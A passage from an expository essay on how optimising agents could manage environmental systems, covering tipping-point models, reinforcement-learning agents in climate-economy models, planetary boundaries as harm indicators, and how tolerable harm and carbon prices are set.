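Barfuss and colleagues made rough estimates for three real systems, with γ between 0.95 and 0.99. For the climate, they assumed almost no recovery. If collapse under high pressure takes around 20 years or less, all three tests favour caution, but if it takes around 50 years or more, optimisation is likely to favour the risky policy. For fisheries, with collapse in about 20 years and recovery in about 50, the answer depends too much on the other numbers to predict. For farmland, the clearest case, they took a collapse time of about 100 years from studies of the Western Australian wheatbelt and assumed that soil recovers in about 300. At γ = 0.97, and with low pressure earning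 half as much as high pressure, the formulas give the risky policy a value of 0.77 on good land and 0.07 on degraded land. The risky policy is therefore optimal, but it falls well short of any plausible standard of sustainability.

They describe these applications as illustrative, and treating the whole climate as one tipping element is, as they say, a huge simplification. The estimates do show that an optimiser can knowingly choose collapse for ordinary-looking values of γ and δ. These calculations involve no faulty measurement or misunderstood goal.

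### What two states leave out

In the model, δ is the same every year, but real pressure accumulates. Carbon builds up in the air and nutrients build up in a lake, so the fiftieth year of high pressure is usually more dangerous than the first. With accumulation, an agent could keep pressure high for a while and then reduce it just before the threshold, much as the fertiliser agent makes exactly 50 units. This works only if the agent knows where the threshold is.

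The agent in the model also knows δ and ρ exactly, but people have to estimate them for a system that has never collapsed, and that system may behave normally until very late. *Avoiding Chaos in Wonderland*, an analysis of a simple model of population, production and pollution, found that conditions could stay fairly stable for decades and then suddenly collapse with little warning, so it recommends keeping well away from the danger zone.

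In the model, low pressure carries no risk of collapse. If it carried even a 0.1% yearly chance, the agent would eventually reach the degraded state under every policy, so none would pass the safety test. As with absolute priority, the designer would have to choose a probability small enough to ignore.

Barfuss and colleagues suggest that constrained optimisation is better than optimising welfare alone. The agent would choose the most valuable policy among those that are both safe and sustainable. In their model, it chooses the cautious policy whenever low pressure yields at least r_min. In a system where pressure accumulates, the designer must also work out which states still allow a safe policy.

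### Limits that are already lost

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics developed by Jean-Pierre Aubin and others, deals with that question. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies it to a lake and the farmers around it. From any state outside the kernel, the lake will fill with algae or farming will become unsustainable, whatever anyone does.

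A system can be within its limits and outside the kernel at the same time. In an invented example, a lake must hold less than 100 tonnes of nitrogen, and it loses 10% of its nitrogen each year. Past farming has left so much in the soil that 12 tonnes a year will wash in for the next decade, even if the fertiliser plant shuts down. If the lake holds 50 tonnes today, it will peak at about 96 and then decline. If it holds 90 tonnes, it will go over the limit in the fourth year. A limit of 100 on the current reading doesn't protect this lake, because the highest level from which anyone could still keep it under 100 is about 63 tonnes.

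A hard cap on the gauge reading might give an agent no reason to hold back at 80 tonnes, and an inspector would find the agent fully compliant. To be useful, the limit has to apply to where the system is heading.

Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, carried out this kind of analysis for a small model of the world economy and climate. It tracks A, the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, Y, yearly economic output, and S, accumulated knowledge of renewable energy:

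dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (0.03 − θA)Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

E is yearly carbon emissions and R is yearly renewable energy production. Each year, natural processes remove 2% of the excess carbon, A, and people forget 2% of what they know about renewables, S. Output grows by 3% a year minus climate damage, and θ is set so that growth stops when A reaches 350 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC). As S rises, renewable energy becomes cheaper and displaces fossil fuel.

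The limits are at most 345 GtC of excess carbon and at least $40 trillion of output a year. The carbon limit matches a CO2 concentration of 450 parts per million, the looser end of the range proposed for the climate boundary. At the stricter end, 350 parts per million, the model's starting point of 240 GtC would already be over the limit. At the start, the equations give emissions of about 10 GtC a year and natural removal of 4.8 GtC, so at that pace excess carbon would reach 345 GtC in about 20 years. If nobody intervenes, the model settles into a fossil-fuel economy with no renewable knowledge and 350 GtC of excess carbon.

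A manager can halve the basic growth rate, use taxes and subsidies to halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, do both, or do neither. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) defines the terms used to map what these options can achieve. In the shelter, the system stays within its limits forever without any management, which here means renewables have become so cheap that emissions fall away by themselves. In the backwaters, the system can stay within its limits forever only if someone keeps managing it, and it can no longer reach the shelter.

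Kittel and colleagues concluded that the model's present-day state lies between the two. They calculated that the world could reach the shelter only by breaking a limit on the way. Otherwise, it could stay within the limits but would depend on management indefinitely.

### An agent at the controls

In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train an agent in this model. In this method, a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. The agent trained on up to 10,000 simulated runs, each starting near the present-day state. It found paths to the shelter that never crossed a limit, though Kittel and colleagues had thought no such paths existed.

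One likely reason for the disagreement is that Kittel and colleagues divide the possible states into a grid. They note that this method can underestimate the set of states from which a target can be reached, so it can miss a narrow route. The agent may also have had stronger taxes and subsidies to work with. In the appendix by Strnad and colleagues, these cut the level of knowledge at which renewables break even to a quarter of normal, whereas Kittel and colleagues cut it to 71%. The figure of a quarter may be a misprint. Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, cut the level only to about 69%, and their single agent still reached the clean, growing economy within the limits in 88% of test runs from varied starting points.

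Strnad and colleagues compared two rewards. The survival reward is 1 at each step that the system is within its limits and 0 otherwise. The boundary distance reward increases with the system's distance from its limits. After long enough training, agents with the distance reward always headed for the shelter. Agents with the survival reward sometimes did the same, and sometimes went to the backwaters and stayed there.

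The survival reward gives an agent no reason to prefer the shelter to the backwaters, since it is 1 forever in both. The difference is large for the people living in this world, because in the shelter they could switch the agent off and still stay within the limits. Kittel and colleagues found that a manager in the backwaters could stay within the limits by holding basic growth at 2.7%. The equations then settle at about 315 GtC of excess carbon and $44 trillion of output, close to both limits. If the manager stops and growth returns to 3%, excess carbon rises to 350 GtC. A designer who rewards an agent only for staying within the limits may therefore get a world that needs the agent to keep it there.

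Rewarding distance from the limits creates a margin. But in the version that Rudd-Jones and colleagues used, the score is the sum of squared distances, so being very far from one limit can make up for being close to another. The agent can also keep increasing its score by raising output, which is harmless in this model only because carbon is the sole harm and growth eventually becomes carbon-free.

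The successful agents all began by slowing growth and supporting renewables together, and later relied mostly on support for renewables to keep output above the social minimum. The path led to the shelter, a permanent solution, if renewable knowledge was high enough at the switch, and to the backwaters, which need permanent management, if it was too low. The outcome therefore depended on when the agents switched, although the system was within its limits during this phase either way.

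### Delay, noise and starting again

Strnad and colleagues also tried a model with seven changing quantities, including population and carbon stored on land, and a social minimum of $7,850 of consumption per person a year. Delayed effects were harder for the agent to handle in this model. Partway through training, it often did nothing between years 20 and 60, and the system then broke the carbon limit, but not until after year 100. The agent needed many more runs to learn to act early. With even longer training, its performance fell again, perhaps because its stored experience had filled up with late, uneventful years and held too few examples of the important early decisions.

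Noise harmed performance more than missing information did. An agent that could see only population, capital and renewable knowledge, with no climate data, eventually did about as well as one that could see everything. But when Strnad and colleagues added random errors to what the agent observed, its performance in the more complex model fell sharply. An agent managing a real lake or climate would have to deal with both missing and wrong data.

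A more basic obstacle to using these results is that the agent learned where the limits were by crossing them, probably thousands of times. Each crossing ended the training run, and the simulation started again. Nobody can train an agent that way on a real tipping element, so its policy can be no better than the simulation. Strnad and colleagues recognise the problem and compare it to the AI safety question of how an agent can explore without doing something catastrophic.

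In a later study, Rudd-Jones and colleagues let up to eight agents share one atmosphere and, in some experiments, gave them different goals. When all the agents had the distance reward, they reached the clean economy in 90% to 94% of runs after long training, although those longer experiments used only two random seeds. When one of two agents was rewarded for adding carbon to the atmosphere, the other couldn't prevent failure. Two agents with the same reward also succeeded less often when climate damage hardly affected one of them, which left that agent with little evidence that its emissions mattered.

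In some of the competitive runs, an agent without discounting could earn more by holding off the carbon-seeking agent and collecting rewards near the limits than by reaching the clean economy, which ended the run. Rudd-Jones and colleagues added discounting to remove this incentive. Although heavier discounting made the optimiser more likely to risk collapse in the two-state model, the competitive runs show that a designer can't assume less discounting is always better.

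Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025), in *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, built a smaller model with an explicit tipping point. A natural resource stops regenerating when it falls below a critical level, and people must consume enough of it to meet their basic needs. About 91% of the consumption and efficiency settings they sampled failed to sustain the resource, meet basic needs, or both. Their agent learned to move step by step from a failing setting to one that met both conditions. They found that the discount factor (γ) was key because the path was long and the first steps brought no improvement. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.1% as much as one now, and at γ = 0.8 it counts for 11%.

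They combined the environmental and social results for each setting into one score, so that a good result on one couldn't hide a failure on the other. They concede that this isn't strong sustainability, because among settings that pass, a better result on one can offset a weaker result on the other. Each setting's score also comes from a separate simulation, so the agent can pass through a setting that destroys the resource and find the resource intact at the next one.

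## Planetary boundaries as measures of harm

The carbon limit in Kittel and colleagues' model matches one from the planetary boundaries framework, the best-known attempt to put numbers on how much disturbance the Earth can take. Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) proposed the framework in *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity*. They named nine processes that keep the planet in the fairly stable condition of the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. For each process, they looked for a control variable, a measurable quantity that shows how far people have disturbed it.

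A designer who needs a harm indicator and a limit could take both from the framework. But it was built to describe the state of the planet, and an agent would use it to choose actions. Some of the control variables would work much better than others for that purpose.

### How a boundary gets its number

Climate records suggest that the planet was largely free of ice until CO2 in the air fell below about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues therefore treated 350 to 550 ppm as a zone of uncertainty and put the boundary at 350, the cautious end. In 2015, Steffen and colleagues narrowed the zone to 350 to 450 ppm. In recent assessments, 450 ppm is the high-risk line, beyond which severe and irreversible damage becomes a strong possibility.

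Above 350 ppm, scientists can't rule out that the climate will break down, but the figure is not an estimate of the point at which it would. Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026) explains that the risk then grows with the size and length of the overshoot. Neither line comes with a probability, so a designer can't derive the ε of a chance constraint from them.

In 2009 the framework had no numbers for aerosols (fine particles in the air) or chemical pollution, and humanity had crossed three boundaries. In the 2015 revision the count was four, according to Global Agriculture's *Planetary Health Check*. A 2023 study was the first to assess all nine processes, and it found that humanity had crossed six boundaries. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has published a yearly update since 2024.

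The latest assessment, Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (21 September 2026), reports that seven of the nine boundaries have been crossed. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) lists climate, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities (synthetic chemicals, plastics and other human inventions) in the high-risk zone. Land, freshwater and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk, and only ozone and aerosols remain within their global boundaries.

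The table's boundaries, high-risk lines and 2025 readings come from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025). The 2026 readings come from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), part of an online companion to the 2026 report.

| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 reading | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | CO2 in the air (ppm) | 350 | 450 | 423 | 426 |
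| Climate | Radiative forcing, the extra heat trapped (W/m²) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.97 | 3.1 |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species-years | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 | 100 |
| Biosphere integrity | Share of plant growth people take | 10% | 20% | 30% | 21% |
| Land | Share of original forest remaining | 75% | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| Freshwater | Land with disturbed streamflow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
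| Freshwater | Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22% | 22% |
| Nutrient flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 | 165 |
| Nutrient flows | Mined phosphorus put on cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.06 |
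| Ozone | Average ozone (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 286 | 286 |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | None | Above 0% | Above 0% |

For forest, ozone and aragonite, lower readings are worse. Many sea creatures build shells and skeletons from the mineral aragonite, and its saturation shows how easily they can do so.

Heute's *Wir erleben planetare Krise unter unserer Aufsicht* (2026) reports that all seven crossed boundaries are at their highest measured overshoot. If so, new data or methods must explain why several 2026 readings look better than those for 2025, such as the lower share of plant growth taken by people and the higher share of forest remaining. The size of the revision to the plant-growth figure is unclear, since Miljö & Utveckling give the share in the published report as about a quarter, not 21%.

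Scientists also revise the boundaries. They set the boundary for aragonite saturation in the ocean at 80% of its pre-industrial level. They first estimated that level at 3.44, which put the boundary at about 2.75. The 2025 edition used a higher estimate, which raised the boundary to 2.86, so the ocean's level of 2.84 now counts as a breach, although it would have been within the earlier boundary.

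Scientists routinely revise their figures, so an agent rewarded for each yearly improvement could earn a reward merely because somebody recalculated the forest figure. To prevent this, a designer would have to use one fixed version of the data or recompute the earlier readings whenever the method changed.

### Carbon dioxide

CO2 has clear advantages as an indicator. Scientists can measure it precisely, and it mixes through the whole atmosphere. A tonne emitted in one country therefore has much the same effect on the climate as a tonne emitted in another, so an agent gains nothing by moving its emissions between countries.

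No single agent can detect its own effect on the atmospheric concentration of CO2. Adding about 7.8 billion tonnes of CO2 to the air raises the concentration by 1 ppm. If a plant emits a million tonnes a year and land and sea absorb half, it raises the concentration by about 0.00006 ppm a year, which is far too small to measure. The plant's own emissions are the usable indicator, and the concentration helps people decide how large total emissions can be.

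The boundary also can't serve as a cap. The concentration is already 426 ppm, and no action available to the agent can bring it below 350, so a hard constraint at that level rules out every plan. A cap at the high-risk line of 450 would still allow some plans, but if the concentration keeps rising by 3 ppm a year, as it did between the last two readings, it will reach 450 in eight years.

Radiative forcing, the second climate variable, includes the effects of greenhouse gases other than CO2, such as methane and the nitrous oxide that the fertiliser plant's treatment emitted. It is more than twice its high-risk line, while CO2 is still below its own. An agent that had to limit only CO2 would have no reason to avoid emitting the others.

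Radiative forcing has a weakness as a measure because it is a net figure. Sulphate particles reflect sunlight and cool the planet, so an agent could lower forcing by adding them to the air, even if greenhouse gas levels stayed the same.

### Nitrogen

Nitrogen fixation turns the inert nitrogen in the air into forms that plants can use. Fertiliser factories do it industrially, and bacteria do it in the roots of crops such as soybeans. Rockström and colleagues first guessed the boundary at 35 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of what people then fixed. The 2015 revision raised it to 62 million, a figure Wim de Vries and colleagues derived from a strict standard for nitrogen in surface water. People now fix 165 million tonnes a year, 2.7 times the revised boundary.

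Nitrogen fixation is easy to check because fertiliser factories can measure how much they fix. But it measures the nitrogen people put on fields, while most of the harm comes from the nitrogen that escapes. If farmers apply 100 tonnes and crops take up 50, the other 50 can reach the air or water. If better timing raises uptake to 80 tonnes, only 20 can escape, but measured fixation is still 100. An agent with a cap on fixation would produce up to the cap and have no reason to help farmers waste less.

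The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research proposes switching to agricultural surplus, which is roughly the nitrogen that people add minus the nitrogen that leaves in the harvest. In the example, the surplus falls from 50 to 20. The institute also wants to count nitrogen from burning fossil fuels, which the present variable omits. Surplus is more closely related to the damage, but much of it depends on farmers, so a plant would need data from fields it doesn't control.

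Neither version records where the nitrogen goes. Suppose two rivers can each absorb 10 tonnes a year and the cap on the total is 20. An agent can put all 20 tonnes into one river and still comply. A cost-minimising agent will do this if that river is closer to the plant and transport costs money.

### Three ways to measure living nature

The framework has used three main indicators for the biosphere. The oldest is the extinction rate, with a boundary of 10 extinctions per million species-years. There are about 10,000 species of birds, or 100,000 species-years per decade, so for birds the boundary is one extinction every ten years. An agent could clear forest for years while the reading stayed at zero. By the time biologists confirm that a species has died out, the agent can't undo the harm. The 2025 reading is also uncertain by a factor of ten.

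In 2015 Steffen and colleagues added the biodiversity intactness index, which estimates the average abundance of an area's original species compared with their numbers before heavy human impact. The index falls with damage long before species go extinct. They suggested a boundary of 90%, but their zone of uncertainty extended down to 30%. Newbold and colleagues (2016), in *Has Land Use Pushed Terrestrial Biodiversity Beyond the Planetary Boundary?*, estimated that the index was below 90% on 58% of the world's land. How serious that is depends heavily on where in the zone the danger lies.

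Richardson and colleagues dropped the index in their 2023 revision because it was too weakly linked to how the Earth system works. They replaced it with human appropriation of net primary production, the new plant matter that grows each year. People appropriate this production by harvesting it or by converting land so that less grows. The new variable tracks how much energy remains for other living things, and researchers can estimate it from satellite data, farm statistics and models.

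An agent would behave differently under each measure. Suppose it replaces a native forest with a single fast-growing tree species and harvests very little. Many of the original species disappear, so the intactness index falls, but the new variable still looks good because plenty of plant growth remains for other organisms. The new variable may well be better for monitoring the planet, but it would protect that forest less well from an optimiser.

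### How other readings can mislead an agent

The aerosol variable is the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres. Scientists track it because uneven haze can shift tropical rainfall. The north is hazier, so an optimiser told to reduce the difference could add haze to the south. This follows from the definition, but someone reading the figure in a yearly report would be unlikely to think of it.

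A global measure can also look safe while a regional one exceeds its limit. The hemispheric difference is about 0.06, well below its boundary of 0.10. But in *State of one planetary boundary critical in India, South Asia*, Basu (2026) reports that the haze itself measures about 0.32 over South Asia, above a proposed regional limit of 0.25. Dense haze there can weaken the monsoon. In January 2026, the Earth Commission's *Safe boundaries* page reported a study that supports the regional limit, linking higher particle levels to a greater risk of severe drought.

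Other control variables have gaps too:

| Control variable | How the reading could stay good while harm grows |
|---|---|
| Forest remaining | The agent thins or fragments a forest without reducing its area |
| Disturbed streamflow or soil moisture | The agent takes more water where the land already counts as disturbed |
| Mined phosphorus on cropland | The agent causes pollution from manure or sewage, which the variable doesn't count |
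| Aragonite saturation | Damage occurs in polar or coastal water while the global average barely moves |
| Average ozone | A seasonal hole opens over Antarctica while the global average stays above the boundary |

Ozone nevertheless comes closest to a success. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments banned the main chemicals that destroy it, and the layer is slowly recovering. They limited specific manufactured substances, whose production could be counted, and used ozone measurements to check whether the policy was working. An agent could follow a similar rule, but a list containing only the older refrigerants and propellants would miss nitrous oxide from fertiliser, which also depletes ozone.

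Novel entities are the hardest to measure. The control variable is the share of synthetic chemicals that people release without adequate safety testing, and the boundary is zero. Nobody has a reliable figure, so the assessments record only that humanity has crossed the boundary. If an agent releases 100 chemicals, 10 of them untested, the share is 10%. Releasing 900 more tested chemicals would lower the share to 1%, but the 10 untested ones would still be there. Even a share of zero wouldn't guarantee safety, since a tested chemical can be harmful in large amounts or in mixtures.

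The 2025 edition proposes tracking these substances through production, release, spread and effects on the Earth system. For an agent, a simpler rule might work better for now, such as forbidding it to release any substance that isn't on an approved list. That rule doesn't depend on a global measurement, though somebody still has to test the substances and maintain the list.

### Limits that affect each other

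The boundaries affect one another. CO2 both warms the climate and acidifies the ocean, and clearing forest releases carbon and changes rainfall. *Human Impacts on Planetary Boundaries Amplified by Earth System Interactions* (Lade et al., 2020) found that such links mostly make the effects of human activity worse.

A small invented example shows what this does to separate caps. Suppose two harms each have a limit of 25, and each unit of one adds 0.4 units of the other. If an agent directly causes an amount a of both, each settles at the level h that solves

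h = a + 0.4h

so h = a/0.6. With 25 units of direct harm, both totals reach about 42. To keep both at 25, the agent must stop at 15. A designer who caps the agent's direct discharges at the published limits, one at a time, allows two-thirds too much.

Reducing one harm can also increase another. Cleaning up sulphate haze improves the air but removes the haze's cooling effect. Using more fertiliser can produce the same food on less land, which may spare forest but adds nitrogen. An agent with a limit on only one of these harms may meet it by making another worse, as with the fertiliser plant's nitrous oxide.

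### Boundaries that count harm to people

A world could stay within every planetary boundary and still be a bad place for many people. Rockström, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tried to account for this in *Safe and Just Earth System Boundaries*, a study from the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists. For each process, they looked for a safe limit, which protects the stability of the Earth system, and a just limit, which also avoids significant harm to people. They count widespread loss of lives, livelihoods, homes or access to food and water as significant harm.

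"Safe and just Earth system boundaries" sets the safe limit for climate at 1.5°C of warming and the just limit at 1°C. It notes that tens of millions of people already faced dangerous combinations of heat and humidity at 1°C. For nitrogen surplus, it sets the safe limit at 61 million tonnes a year and lowers the just limit to 57 million to account for nitrate in drinking water. The actual surplus was about 119 million tonnes.

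They also mapped some of the limits locally and found that people had crossed at least two of them on about half of the world's land, where 86% of the population lives. This partly solves the problem of the two rivers, because a good result in one place can't hide a bad one elsewhere.

For aerosols, the just limit is an annual average of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. This would probably be a better indicator for an agent than most of the planetary variables, because monitors can measure particles hourly near a plant and doctors have good evidence of how the particles affect lungs and hearts. The designer would still have to apply the limit wherever people live, since an agent that only had to keep the regional average low could leave one neighbourhood in thick smoke.

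The temperature limit is much less useful for steering an agent. Warming responds slowly, and the world has already passed 1°C, so a cap at that level has the same problem as a cap of 350 ppm. Adding justice to the framework improves the list of harms, but it doesn't by itself make each harm easier to control.

### The dispute over thresholds

Some ecologists reject part of the framework. In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity: Implausible Science, Pernicious Policies*, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) argued that there is no good evidence of a global level of biodiversity loss at which ecosystems suddenly fail. Losses do damage from the beginning, and most of it is local. They also feared that a "safe operating space" would encourage people to think that losses inside it don't matter.

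In *Does the Terrestrial Biosphere Have Planetary Tipping Points?*, Brook and colleagues (2013) questioned how a global shift would happen. Land ecosystems on different continents are only weakly connected and respond differently to human pressure, so many local collapses would add up to a fairly smooth global decline.

Rockström, Richardson and colleagues (2018) replied in *Planetary Boundaries: Separating Fact from Fiction* that a boundary is not the same as a tipping point and that the framework doesn't assume a global threshold for every process. The first papers had indeed separated processes with likely global thresholds, such as climate, from slower ones without a known threshold, such as land use and biodiversity. On this account, the boundary marks where risk starts to rise too far, and its purpose is to prevent further decline. Montoya and colleagues weren't satisfied and asked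 why anyone should call something a planetary boundary if it isn't planetary and the boundary is undefined.

The critics seem to have the stronger case on biodiversity. The framework's zone of uncertainty, from 30% to 90%, barely narrows down where the danger point lies, and its own developers dropped the intactness index after eight years. The objection is much weaker for climate, where ice sheets and other tipping elements give good reason to expect abrupt changes, even if the exact thresholds are uncertain.

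The dispute also affects what form an agent's limit should take. If damage rises steeply near some level, Weitzman's argument supports a cap below it. If damage grows steadily from the first hectare cleared, a cap leaves the agent free to cause all the damage up to that line, as the fertiliser agent does. Some fear that people would treat a boundary as permission to pollute up to it. Governments may or may not do this, but a maximiser with a cap would. For a harm without a threshold, a price on every unit, perhaps with local caps for the most valuable places, would fit the evidence better.

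### Output that grows sixteenfold between readings

Even a good indicator can reveal harm too late. If an agent doubles its output every three months and someone measures the harm once a year, output grows 16-fold (2⁴) between measurements.

The original fertiliser plant causes harm of y²/100, where y is its output, and the tolerance is 25. At the first reading it makes 10 units, so the harm is 1, or 4% of the tolerance. A year later it makes 160 units and the harm is 256, about ten times the tolerance. Output passed 50 units, where harm reaches the tolerance, after about seven months, so the plant has been over the limit for about five months before anyone knows.

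If output doubles every T months and D months pass before anyone can respond, output grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) in that time. With a doubling time of three months and a delay of a year, that factor is 16, so harm that is proportional to output must be no higher than 25/16, or about 1.6, at one reading to stay within 25 until the next. If harm is proportional to the square of output, it must be no higher than 25/256, or about 0.1.

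For harms that accumulate, the relevant quantity is the total added between readings. If the agent's rate of emissions doubles every three months, it emits about 5.4 times as much in the year between readings as it would have at its starting rate. If the gas stays in the air for centuries, stopping emissions at the next reading doesn't remove the extra gas already emitted.

The yearly assessments were designed for slower change. The freshwater readings in the 2025 edition describe conditions from 2010 to 2019, so even the newest data were about six years old. An economy growing at 3% a year expands by about 19% in six years. An agent doubling every three months would double 24 times, a factor of about 17 million, so it would run into some physical limit long before the readings reflected its growth. Few factories could grow this fast, but a service run by copies of a software agent might.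 Five of the twelve numerical readings for 2026 are the same as in 2025, and an agent that did serious damage during the year might see no change in any of them.

One remedy is to limit growth in output between readings. If the last reading was h and the cap is d, the fertiliser agent can safely multiply its output by at most √(d/h) before the next reading. With a harm of 1 and a cap of 25, output can grow at most fivefold. The rule works only if the formula linking output to harm is right.

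More frequent readings would also help, but not where the delay is natural. Nitrogen can take decades to travel through groundwater, and a species can die out long after it has lost most of its habitat. For such harms, a designer would do better to limit things the agent does and can report daily, such as emissions or land cleared, and revise those limits periodically using the planetary readings.

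That makes the agent's emissions a proxy for the state of the planet, and the relationship between the two can change. Land and sea have absorbed about half of the CO2 that people have emitted, but Miljö & Utveckling report that uptake on land has been roughly flat since 2000 and that models may overestimate future uptake. If the share absorbed fell from 50% to 40%, the same emissions would raise the atmospheric concentration 20% faster, even if every agent kept to its limit.

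## How a tolerable level of harm is decided

The fertiliser agent's tolerance of 25 was an invented number. To choose a real one, a designer has to settle a question of fact (what 25 units of harm would do to the river) and a question of value (whether the people downstream should have to accept it).

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks in Great Britain, once used two committees to set limits on hazardous substances in workplace air. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes the process. A scientific committee first looked for a level of exposure that carried minimal risk to health. If firms could meet that level through good practice, it became the limit. For many substances that cause cancer or asthma, the committee couldn't find a safe level, so a second committee weighed the danger to health against the cost of reducing exposure. Scientific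 evidence could therefore determine the limit only for substances with a threshold for harm, and even then somebody had to decide what risk counted as minimal.

The two questions are easy to confuse. HSE's *Asbestos control limit review published* explains why the regulator kept its existing asbestos limit. One reason was that lower levels are hard to measure, which is a matter of fact. Another was that a lower limit would cost businesses a lot without a proportionate reduction in exposure, which is partly a judgement about how much a given reduction is worth.

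Governments turn such judgements into numbers in two main ways. They put a price on harm and compare it with the benefits, or they set a threshold and forbid whatever exceeds it.

### Pricing the risk of death

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the usual way to put a price on a risk of death. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million in 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes.

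Economists can study what people pay, but they can't determine from this whose deaths should count for more. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at about $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), partly because the evidence came from only four surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and Orlando. It also had concerns about fairness and consistency, since the value of a person's life would have halved on their eighteenth birthday, and the same reasoning might have led the commission to protect the elderly less. A single value for everyone also rests on the judgement that a death at 8 and a death at 80 are equally bad.

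The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a risky price of harm to give an optimiser. The UK's Health and Safety Executive warned that its own version, about £1 million in 2001, was not the value of a real person's life. But an agent charged $14.2 million per expected death would treat a 1-in-100,000 risk to each of 100,000 people as exactly as bad as the certain death of one of them, and would choose either for a profit of $14.3 million. Hardly anyone who would accept $142 for the small risk would sell their life for 100,000 times as much.

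### A carbon price without an official figure

The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm from emitting one more tonne of CO2, in today's money. Economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with an extra tonne. They then add up the yearly differences in damage, giving less weight to later years.

US agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The figure has ranged from $42 to $190 a ton, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. The United States now has no official figure. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that new guidance had revoked the $190 estimate and barred agencies from pricing climate damage unless their statutes plainly required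 it. The White House expected such cases to be "few to none", according to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025).

One official reason was that the calculation has a poor basis in empirical science, a claim by the president that the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) repeats. The journalist Lisa Friedman reported that the memo also questioned whether human emissions are changing the climate, despite the scientific consensus that they are. Uncertainty about the right price is a poor reason to use no price, because an agent then treats the harm as free.

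Suppose an agent runs a plant that emits a million tonnes of CO2 a year and earns $100 million a year before any climate cost. If its carbon price is $190 a tonne, the climate cost is $190 million and the agent shuts the plant. At $42 a tonne, it keeps the plant open but would pay up to $42 to avoid each tonne. With no carbon price, it would spend nothing to cut emissions, even though each tonne does the same damage in all three cases.

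Leaving a harm out of an analysis can also change its result. In February 2026, the US government revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger human health, which was the legal basis for regulating them (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* compares the official analysis of the repeal with those of related rules adopted in 2024. The 2024 analyses found that the rules would bring net benefits. The 2026 analysis found net benefits from the repeal in three of its four scenarios, but it left out the health effects of other air pollutants.

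The British government bases its carbon values on the cost of meeting its emissions targets, so it has largely avoided estimating climate damage. Parliament and ministers in effect choose a cap, and economists work out the carbon price needed to meet it.

### Harm a century away

Much of the disagreement over the social cost of carbon is about discounting, which economists usually express as a yearly rate r instead of a discount factor. A harm H that happens t years from now then has a present value of

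H/(1 + r)ᵗ

One billion dollars of harm in 100 years is worth about $138 million today at a discount rate of 2%, and $7.6 million at 5%, so an agent using the lower rate would be willing to spend about 18 times as much now to prevent it. Official estimates also depend on the rate. The US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of $190 uses a rate of 2%, and the same 2023 study gives $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

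Economists often build the rate from three parts:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is how much less people's welfare counts each year only because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used roughly 0.1% for ρ, 1 for η and 1.3% for g, which gives 1.4%. William Nordhaus, an economist who built one of the main models of climate and growth, used values closer to 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which give 5.5%. The billion dollars is worth $249 million today on Stern's numbers and under $5 million on Nordhaus's.

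The growth rate, g, is a factual matter to be forecast. ρ is an ethical judgement about whether a child born in 2100 should count for less than one born today. The remaining number, η, is partly factual and partly ethical, because people's behaviour offers some evidence about it, but it also determines how much a gain to the poor outweighs a gain to the rich.

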